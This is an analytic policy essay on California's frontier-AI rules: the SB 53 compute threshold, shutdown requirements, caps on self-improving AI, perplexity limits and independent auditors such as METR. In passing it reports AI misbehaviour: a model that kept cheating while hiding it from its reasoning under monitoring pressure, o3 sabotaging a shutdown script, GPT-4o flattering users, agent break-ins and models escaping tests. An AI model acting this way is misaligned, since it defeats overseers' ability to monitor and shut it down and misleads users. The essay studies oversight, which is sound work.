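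### Why a required method can go wrong

Coglianese and Crum argue in *Regulating Multifunctionality* that AI varies too much and changes too fast for prescriptive rules. One model can draft a contract, write software and answer a medical question, and a safeguard that suits one of those uses may do nothing for another. The developer may also replace the model within months. Governor Newsom raised a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. A California State Assembly analysis quotes him as saying that any effective framework for AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself".

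A specific rule that Schuett and colleagues offer only as an illustration shows the danger. It would require developers to fine-tune their models using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the highly rated kind more common. In 2024 this was a standard way of making a chatbot helpful and well behaved, so a legislature could reasonably have required it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The update would have complied with the rule, yet OpenAI partly blamed the problem on human feedback, in the form of an added training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

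A rule can also backfire from the start, even one that might seem obvious to a legislature. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some have written down plans to cheat on a task. A rule requiring developers to penalise such plans during training could make the cheating harder to catch. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested this kind of penalty and reported the results in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Under strong enough training pressure, the model went on cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

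Once OpenAI had published that result, a legislative aide could read it and avoid the mistake without having trained a model. Rule-writers have more difficulty with results that developers have kept to themselves or not found yet.

### What a fixed rule is good for

Schuett and colleagues also point out that specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, for example, the two sides argued over what an ambiguous framework required. If the law had instead required every developer to monitor large-scale internal use with a system that could stop an action before it happened, there would have been little to interpret, because OpenAI's monitoring only checked activity afterwards.

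A fixed rule also sets minimum safeguards, which SB 53 does not. If the law required two employees to approve any copy of a model's weights, even the least careful developer would have to comply. But some companies will do no more than the rule requires, a "box-ticking attitude" that Schuett and colleagues warn about.

Boilers show how prescriptive rules can succeed in a dangerous industry. In 1905, a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state adopted boiler rules two years later, and by 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers had published a much fuller code, including rules on materials, wall thickness and safety valves. Many states and cities gave the code legal force, and the society still revises it regularly. Explosions became much rarer, although better steel and welding helped too.

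Manufacturers, users and insurers worked out how thick a boiler wall should be through the society's committees, and governments made the result compulsory, so legislatures didn't need to work it out themselves. The committees could draw on decades of burst boilers, and their members broadly agreed on why boilers burst. Frontier AI developers, however, have no comparable record of failures, and they keep much of what they know private.

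### Is it time for more specific rules?

In 2024, Schuett and colleagues advised starting with principles, based on seven assumptions. They said that anyone who disputes those assumptions might prefer a more rules-heavy approach. Several of the assumptions have since become easier to check.

| Assumption in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Still largely true, but models escaping from tests is now a documented risk |
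| Many safety practices are immature | True of tests for dangerous abilities, less true of protecting model weights |
| Developers are best placed to devise new safety practices | Still largely true |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Still true |
| Regulators have limited expertise and access to information | Access has improved in the EU since August 2026, less so in California |
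| Regulators judge a company's practices better than they write detailed rules | Barely tested in California, where no official has to approve a framework |
| Developers can handle uncertainty about what the rules require | Probably true of the largest companies |

Most of these assumptions still hold, so the case for a general move to detailed rules is weak. But Schuett and colleagues think some requirements could already be specific, and that the right level of detail varies by requirement. The best candidates for specific rules are probably measures that depend on established fields such as cybersecurity. For example, a law could require developers to keep logs where the model under test cannot alter them, or to run hacking tests on computers with no route to the internet. If developers objected that some realistic tests need outside software, the rule would need an exception, which would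 take more technical knowledge to draft than the rule itself.

California also has reason to consider a few fixed rules now, because Schuett and colleagues' advice depends on close oversight, which SB 53 mostly lacks. A state with few people able to judge a framework may get more from a simple rule that an ordinary inspector can check, even if the rule is cruder than those in a good framework.

### The number inside SB 53

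SB 53 already contains one specific technical provision. A model counts as a frontier model only if its developer used more than 10^26 computing operations, such as additions and multiplications, to train it. This threshold determines which models the law's duties apply to, but does not itself require developers to do anything.

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text used to train it can estimate how many operations the training took. For a typical language model, the number is about 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. The formula uses 6 because each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and another four to work out how the parameters should change.

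Meta trained Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of California's threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released later that year, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or one-thirtieth of the threshold.

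An outsider can also make a rough estimate from the hardware. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second and working at 40% of capacity, would pass 10^26 operations in about 29 days. So it takes little builder expertise to decide whether a model is over the threshold.

Choosing the number was the harder judgment. It is a proxy for a model's ability to contribute to a catastrophe, because models trained with more computing power have generally been more capable. President Biden used the same figure in a 2023 executive order, when no known model had reached it. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, Eric Schmidt was among those who recommended it. Even this simple provision therefore relied on advice from the industry, including from Schmidt, who had said that nobody in government could get AI regulation right.

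The threshold of 10^26 operations becomes less suitable as developers learn to train models more efficiently. The Reason Foundation notes that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has often halved every 16 months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that it halved about every eight months for language models. If the requirement halves every *h* months, then after *t* months a developer can match a model at the threshold with 10^26 × 2^(−*t*/*h*) operations.

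| Time since the threshold was right | Operations needed if they halve every 16 months | If they halve every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 years | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^24 |

On the faster estimate, after three years a developer could build a model as capable as one at the threshold with less than a twentieth of the computing power, and the definition would not cover it. The law would still cover older, less efficient models that had become unremarkable.

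Training computation also leaves out some sources of ability. A developer can train a small model to imitate a large one, and the small model's training computation may stay below the threshold. A model may also do better when it reasons longer about each answer, which adds nothing to its training computation. SB 53 does count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages.

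In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models had passed California's 10^26 threshold, including some from OpenAI and xAI. DeepSeek's latest models fell below it. US government tests had found those models far more vulnerable than similar American models to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricks that get around a model's safeguards). Weak safeguards do not prove that a model could cause a catastrophe, but they are a reason to examine it more closely, and the threshold does not prompt California to do that.

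Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute thresholds as a first filter for finding models that deserve scrutiny, but not as a way to decide which safeguards a model needs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also treats computing power as an initial filter. SB 53 mostly uses its threshold this way, although models below it get no further review. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may later pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

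### Who can change the number

California's Department of Technology must consider thresholds in federal and international law when it reviews SB 53's definitions each year, starting in 2027 (Regulatory Oversight, *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements*, 2025). Under the statute, it must also favour simple definitions that developers can apply before training begins and outsiders can verify. These criteria favour counting operations over testing abilities, because nobody can test a model before it is trained.

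The annual review is a good way to notice that the number is out of date, but correcting it is slow because only the Legislature can change the definition. If the department made a recommendation in early 2027, legislators might pass a bill that September, and it would normally take effect in January 2028. Lawfare describes the review as a feedback loop that lets the law adapt promptly, which seems optimistic given this timeline.

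The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Llama 3.1 is above that threshold and DeepSeek-V3 is below it. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, a developer could match a 10^26 model with 10^25 operations after about four and a half years. If it doubles every eight months, this would take a little over two years. Capable models would therefore take longer to fall below the European threshold than California's, but the European rule also covers more models that may not be dangerous.

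The European threshold is also less rigid. A model above it is only presumed to have the "high-impact capabilities" that bring stricter duties. The developer can present evidence that its model does not pose the relevant risks, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold after considering factors such as its abilities and number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new act of the European Parliament. This flexibility corrects some of the errors a fixed number causes, but only if the Commission has staff who can judge what a model can do.

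### A requirement to be able to switch models off

A shutdown requirement is closer to an ordinary safety rule, because the developer has to build something. Under SB 1047, the vetoed 2024 California bill, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a model. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy of the model that the developer controlled. The bill did not require developers to stop copies that other people had downloaded, which would often be impossible. Developers would also have had to consider the disruption that a shutdown might cause to critical infrastructure.

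A legislature can require developers to be able to shut down a model without knowing how to train one. Building that capability is harder than its usual name, "kill switch", suggests. When customers use a model over the internet, the developer can block their requests and stop the computers running the model. But an agent may have already started programs on other companies' machines, and those programs can continue after the model stops. The developer also can't shut down copies of the model that run on stolen weights. A good rule would have to state which of these things a shutdown covers and how quickly each must stop.

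More basically, a shutdown rule depends on monitoring good enough to show when something has gone wrong. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face only from the victim. If so, even a perfect shutdown switch would have made little difference, because nobody at OpenAI knew to use it.

The model must also be unable to interfere with the switch. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple tasks and warned them that a script would shut them down partway through. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow the shutdown. This is a reason to require a switch outside the model's reach and to test it while agents are running. It is not evidence that a model could stop its developer from cutting the power, because the script was on a computer that the model could edit.

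Nuclear power has had similar trouble with a much simpler system. In February 1983, the automatic shutdown system at the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey failed twice in four days because circuit breakers did not open when they should have. Operators shut the reactor down by hand. The following year, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required reactors to have certain backup equipment separate from the main shutdown system. The rule could be that specific because engineers had studied this kind of failure for years and knew how the equipment worked. Regulators would struggle to write an equally exact rule for swarms of AI agents, but they could borrow the principle that a backup should not share the main system's weaknesses.

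### From the September order to the November report

Newsom returned to the idea two years after his veto. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, describes this as a response to public alarm about cyberattacks by agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Newsom's September executive order asked the Government Operations Agency to address the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of requiring a kill switch for frontier models, with outside organisations repeatedly verifying that it worked.

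California Governor Newsom ordered only recommendations about a kill switch for frontier systems, and his order imposes no duty on any developer. Some coverage overstated the order. The summary of the Santa Monica Daily Press' *California Takes Action on AI Safety with Kill Switch* (2026) says that he ordered the kill switch itself.

The main proposal in the agency's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, would reverse the basic choice in SB 53. According to the Governor of California, the state rather than the companies should set mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies. Developers would also have to show that they can shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Johnson explains that this power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

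| Subject | California law in early December 2026 | What the report recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Developers write their own frameworks | The state sets minimum standards |
| Shutdown | SB 53 contains no specific requirement | Developers demonstrate that they can shut models down, and the state can order it in an emergency |
| Critical incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Report within 48 hours, with a wider definition |
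| AI that designs its successors | Developers describe how they manage risks from internal use | The state can cap it, and developers disclose the computing power they use to automate AI development |

Nothing in the third column is law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. The California governor's office selected the favourable reactions in *What they are saying* (2026), so it is poor evidence of how much support the report has. It is more useful as a record of what specialists noticed. For example, Charlie Bullock of LawAI had expected the kill switch section to be "kind of silly", but thought it contained useful advice on how emergency powers should work.

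The proposals are more precise about who should have a power than about how to use it. Of the recommendations Johnson lists, only the 48-hour deadline is one a company could follow exactly as written. The baseline standards would draw on national and international ones, so standards bodies would supply much of the technical content, as they did for boilers. Someone would still have to turn "the ability to shut down" into a test with a time limit, a list of systems that must stop and a pass mark. Bullock similarly says of the incident reporting proposals that a lot depends on the detailed wording of the legislation.

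An emergency order requires less engineering knowledge than a standard, because officials do not have to design a safeguard. But they have to decide quickly whether an emergency exists. If they wait too long, the order is useless, and if they act on a false alarm, they may cut off hospitals and businesses that rely on the model. The developer will usually have the best information about what is happening and a strong financial reason to understate the danger.

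### Capping AI that builds AI

The proposed cap concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The worry is that each generation could build a better one faster than people can check it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also list this among the problems California will have to address beyond SB 53. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling on the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. They wrote that their companies were close to fully automating AI research.

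Bullock summed up the report's proposal as "BANNING RECURSIVE SELF-IMPROVEMENT". The governor's office describes a power to cap recursive self-improvement. The state might use that power to set a high limit, a low limit or no limit.

Whoever set the cap would have to decide what to count. If it applied only to research "without human input", a company could have an employee click "approve" before each experiment. If it limited the share of computing power that AI agents may use for research, officials would have to distinguish experiments designed by an agent from those a person designed and an agent ran. A developer might also use more efficient agents to do more research within the same limit. Answering these questions requires knowing how frontier laboratories work from day to day, so they need builder expertise more than almost anything else in the report.

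The recommended disclosure of computing power is a sensible first step, because the state could learn how much of this research takes place and then choose a limit. But it would share the 10^26 threshold's weakness of measuring the amount of computation, which is easier to count than what the computation achieves.

### A technical yardstick that builders dispute

Legislators who lack the knowledge to choose a technical limit could ask the builders, but two leading developers publicly disagreed about one in late 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Such an agreement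 among companies would need the same kind of measurement as a legal limit.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A tester gives the model a passage and records the probability it assigns to each actual next token. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is 1/(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*). For example, if a model gives four tokens probabilities of ½, ¼, ½ and ¼, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time.

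A limit on perplexity would not become outdated in the way that California's threshold for operations does. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good predictor with a tenth of the computing power, the operation count falls by 90% but the perplexity stays the same. A company could also estimate before training whether a model would pass the limit. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the logarithm of perplexity falls smoothly as computing power increases, by about 11% for every tenfold increase under their best conditions.

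Jared Kaplan, who led that research and is now at Anthropic, responded to OpenAI on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

The first and third objections are connected. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, such as fixing a program or finding a security flaw, and can make it much better at those tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company at its perplexity limit would then have a reason to do more of this training, and its models could become more dangerous while their perplexity stayed the same.

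A company might game the measure by making its model look weaker than it is. Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 80% and the only alternative 20%. Its perplexity on that token is 1/0.8, or 1.25. The company could adjust the final step of the model's calculation so that the probabilities become 60% and 40%, which raises the perplexity to about 1.67. The model still ranks the same token first, so a user who always takes the top choice would get exactly the same text. An evaluator could detect the change with full access to the model, but not from the score alone.

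A limit on how far AI may exceed human ability also cannot simply start from the human score on next-token prediction. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found that people were worse at this task than even fairly small models of the time, which were plainly not more capable than people in general. Someone would have to work out which perplexity corresponds to which dangerous ability, and that relationship may change with each new training method.

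Kaplan's objections seem strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only limit in a law, though it could be useful alongside other measures. Both sides in this dispute have as much builder expertise as anyone, and they are competitors. If a legislature had asked a leading developer for the right technical limit, the answer would have depended on which company it asked.

### When a developer asks for stricter rules

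A developer's advice may also serve its commercial interests. In August 2026, OpenAI asked for SB 53, a law it had opposed, to be strengthened, and faced the charge that stricter rules would hinder its competitors. According to CSIS, OpenAI had earlier advocated licences for powerful frontier models, and licences can also keep new companies out of a market.

A rule that cost every covered developer $20 million a year would take 4% of revenue from a company at SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, but only about 0.03% from Anthropic at its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026. Companies below the threshold are exempt from the strictest duties, so a stricter SB 53 would mainly affect OpenAI's larger rivals unless the Legislature also changed who is covered.

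That may happen. In a reaction to the November report, AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, agreed that large investment in AI research should be enough to make a company a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue. The definition would then cover a well-funded start-up that has nothing to sell yet. The change has a good safety reason, since an unreleased model can escape from a test as easily as a commercial one. It would also put new costs on companies that hope to compete with OpenAI.

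In a famous case, a company used the boiler code against a competitor. In the early 1970s, McDonnell & Miller dominated the American market for devices that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs too low. A smaller company, Hydrolevel, began selling a version with a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the engineering society's subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He helped draft a question to the subcommittee, whose chairman sent an unofficial reply suggesting that such a delay was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then showed the reply to customers. In 1982, the US Supreme Court held the engineering society liable under competition law.

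Those who best understood the shut-off devices included a competitor of the company they were judging. Legislators considering an AI developer's proposal can reduce the danger of self-interested advice by asking for the evidence behind it, consulting the rivals who would bear the cost, and checking whether independent specialists want the same change. OpenAI's general request for a stronger SB 53 does fairly well on the last test, since LawAI had proposed its own amendments. The request also followed an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out. A self-interested motive would not make the request wrong, but it is a reason for officials to have technical advisers who do not work for the companies they regulate.

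## Whether independent verifiers can supply the missing expertise

Officials who want technical advice from outside the companies they regulate could rely on private specialists instead of employing all the advisers themselves. These specialists would examine a developer's models, records and safeguards from the inside and report whether its claims are true. This would spare legislators from having to learn how to build a model and give the public more than the developer's word to rely on. Somebody would still have to decide who counts as a specialist, what they may see and publish, and what happens when they find a problem.

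### A market for private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, proposed an ambitious version of this idea. They argue that legislatures lack the technical knowledge to turn public demands into AI rules, and that an industry left to regulate itself does not answer to voters. Their scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. The government sets an outcome. This can be a number, such as how often a bank's AI may approve a fraudulent transaction, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars.
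2. Private regulators apply for licences, and the government checks whether their methods achieve the outcome.
3. The government requires AI companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator.
4. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements, monitors its customers and penalises violations.

A private regulator of banks might build its own AI tools and require each bank to let those tools sample the bank's transactions automatically. Hadfield and Clark think that such tools are essential and that the public sector is unlikely to build them. A private regulator could also hold licences from several countries, so one group of experts could serve them all.

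Clark co-founded Anthropic, and Hadfield listed OpenAI among her affiliations when the paper came out. Their scheme would make regulation compulsory for both companies, but it would keep government out of most of the technical detail, as Schmidt wanted.

The scheme depends on the government being able to tell a good private regulator from a lax one. For bank fraud, it can count the fraudulent transactions. But a private regulator meant to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened could be lax for years before anyone noticed, and AI companies would have a reason to hire whichever regulator demanded least of them. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated the mortgage securities they sold, and American financial regulators relied on the ratings. According to the official inquiry into the crisis, Moody's later downgraded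 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Hadfield and Clark do not think regulatory markets will work everywhere, and most of the outcomes they use as examples happen often enough for a government to count them.

### What California enacted in September 2026

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. The first, SB 813, has the state's Government Operations Agency designate "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant submits its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency considers the applicant's conflicts of interest, its independence from the companies it assesses, and the skill of its staff. The agency must also have procedures for suspending or removing a verifier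 for reasons such as misrepresentation or cybersecurity lapses.

*SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, describes an earlier version of the bill in which a seven-member state commission would have published two standards for AI systems, one for compliance with state law and one for systems that go well beyond it. Several technology trade associations opposed the bill. The final law has no commission, so the state chooses the assessors but does not write the standard they apply to a model.

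Working groups will help the agency identify suitable standards, and they must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Including competitors is sensible because one company's engineer may notice when another's advice is self-serving, but it helps less when all the companies want the same lenient standard.

SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verifier. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. An audit under a standard identified through the law gives a developer some legal benefit, because it is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm. A careful developer might therefore pay for an audit, but a developer that expects to fail can skip it.

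The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 only a registered auditor may carry out a "covered AI audit", which examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. To register, auditors need only provide contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and a standard operating procedure. The rules for conducting an audit are stricter. Auditors may not assess their own work, must keep their evidence for 10 years, and must describe in the report any material gaps in their access. The report goes to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

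| | Regulatory markets | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the state admits verifiers | Licence, after testing their methods against an outcome | Designation, after reviewing their expertise and methods | Registration, with little review |
| Standard for the AI company | Outcome set by government | Methods and metrics the verifier proposes | State law, with recognised industry standards for the audit where they exist |
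| Must the company use one? | Yes | No | No, but anyone who carries out a covered audit must register |
| Who pays | The company | The company may, at market rates that do not depend on the result | The company may, if the fee is reasonable |
| Deadline in the statute | None, as it is only a proposal | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
| Deadline in the governor's order | None | 1 May 2027 | 1 December 2027 |

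The earlier deadlines come from the September executive order, in which the Governor of California also asked for advice on requiring large developers to host verifiers inside their laboratories. The order did not bring forward the ban on unregistered auditors, which still begins in 2029.

California regulates AI auditors but does not yet require any frontier developer to undergo an audit. It adopted Hadfield and Clark's idea of approved private experts, but not a government-set outcome or a duty to hire one of those experts. There is a case for this order, because a compulsory audit by unqualified people could give false comfort. Illinois took that risk by making audits compulsory from January 2028, whether or not enough competent auditors exist by then.

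### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, has done some of the most detailed outside work on a developer's safety claims. In October 2026 it published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. In that report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July.

For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. Even an unused veto matters, because readers cannot know how many less favorable reviews were never published.

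METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. The reviewers based this mostly on the limits on what the models could do, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

These conclusions are compatible. If a model lacks the ability to carry out a catastrophic plan, the risk is low even if the model is misaligned and poorly monitored. But Anthropic could not rely on that lack of ability with a more capable model, and would then depend on the safeguards and tests that METR found inadequate. An official who read only the headline finding of low risk would not realize how soon it might no longer hold.

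The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is good evidence that verifiers need access as well as skill, because a diligent outsider with only the published document would have formed too favourable a view, however much they knew about AI.

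METR had already disagreed with Anthropic in May, when METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research. METR has also tested the systems that developers use to monitor their own agents. Its list of publications, *Updates*, reports that a staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI in the autumn also found new vulnerabilities.

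An outside verifier sometimes helps before it reads any records. Anthropic found its models' first three break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, the company discovered a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic might have found the fourth case anyway, but having to hand over complete records gave it a reason to check whether any were missing.

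### What the public gets to see

In November, METR published a much deeper investigation into how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

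This reason deserves some weight, because if the speed of AI research is itself a danger, publishing ways to increase it could undermine safety. METR could also say that material had been redacted and whether its findings relied on that material, which is more than most readers of a company's safety report learn. Still, a reader who doubts METR's conclusions has little to check them against, and METR itself found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

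In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the risk report. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. A speed-up of 1.2 would also fall short of a doubling, so the public wording was accurate but left out most of what a policymaker would want to know.

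Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries more broadly about relying on evaluators' private judgment. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and that a model may score well only because training taught it to game the tests. Companies also seldom make the kind of structured claim about risk that an auditor could cleanly verify. She thinks the words "verifying" and "auditing" imply a more mature science than exists, and that this science cannot develop into shared standards if the evidence stays hidden.

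Her objection applies more strongly to some claims than others. An auditor can use records to establish whether a promised test took place, whether monitoring covered every training run, or who approved a release. But whether a model that behaved well in the test would behave well outside it is a research question, and an evaluator with an employee's access may be nearly as unsure of the answer as the developer.

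### Access on the developer's terms

Five days before the October review appeared, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a frontier company's systems and what the company understands. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compared the team to resident bank examiners. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models.

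| | METR's October review of Anthropic | METR's embedded team at Anthropic | OpenAI's four embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One section of the internal risk report | Broad access, similar to an employee's | Agreed separately with each organisation |
| Can the developer stop publication? | Yes, by veto | No | No, but it can request a delay |
| What can the developer redact? | Any part | Sensitive information, within narrow limits | Confidential information |

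Losing the veto is a real improvement, but "narrow" can be interpreted loosely, as the November redactions suggest. Anthropic's other evaluators also get less access and weaker rights to publish than METR does. OpenAI's agreed scopes could be a serious limit too. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI excluded its own response and the performance of its safeguards from the scope, two of the things the public most needed to know about.

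The comparison with bank examiners leaves out their legal authority. A bank cannot send its examiner away, and the examiner's agency can order changes. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. SE Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced the new terms, but those terms still depend on the company's consent. METR can embarrass Anthropic by publishing a critical report or announcing that it has lost access, but it cannot delay a release.

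Embarrassment has some influence on Anthropic while the company wants a reputation for safety, and less on a developer that does not care about one. Voluntary arrangements therefore tend to reach the companies that need them least. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered a pilot exercise with a good share of the industry's leaders (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), but xAI did not take part.

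A statute could fix most of these problems, and writing it would take little technical knowledge. It could give verifiers a right of access, bar developers from vetoing reports, and have a public official who can read the full version decide disputes over redactions. Anthropic has supported part of this. In a June 2026 proposal reprinted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it said the law should require developers to engage an independent evaluator with access to the unredacted risk report. The evaluator would publish a review and could criticise the developer, but could not disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture or cost.

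### Who pays the verifier

Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic, when it announced the arrangement, said pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator who wants another contract next year has a reason to be lenient this year, even if the fee does not depend on the findings. SB 813 and AB 1405 prohibit or discourage the most obvious conflicts of interest but leave this one in place.

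*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but 59% actually did. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

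California could copy the central fund and the assignment of auditors without knowing anything about AI. Assigning them by lottery requires several qualified evaluators to choose from, though, and for now there are too few. The repeat measurements are harder to copy. In Gujarat, a second team could check a reading by measuring the same chimney, but two competent teams might examine the same AI model and disagree about whether it was hiding something. They could at least check each other's accounts of which tests the company had run.

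Philanthropy can also reduce verifiers' dependence on fees. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Such funding doesn't help verifiers get access, and it makes public oversight depend on what donors choose to support.

### A small group of people who know each other

METR is involved in most of the arrangements described so far, at two rival companies, because few other organisations can do the work. Its expertise came partly from the industry. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and helped write the October review, used to work at OpenAI. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the independence rules for accountants.

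Strict independence rules would exclude many people with builder expertise, while looser rules would let friends and future colleagues review one another. AB 1405 leans towards looser rules. It bars an auditor from assigning anyone who worked for the audited company on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version in CalMatters prohibits seeking or accepting a job only during the audit, so an evaluator could write a favourable report and accept a job at the company as soon as the audit ends.

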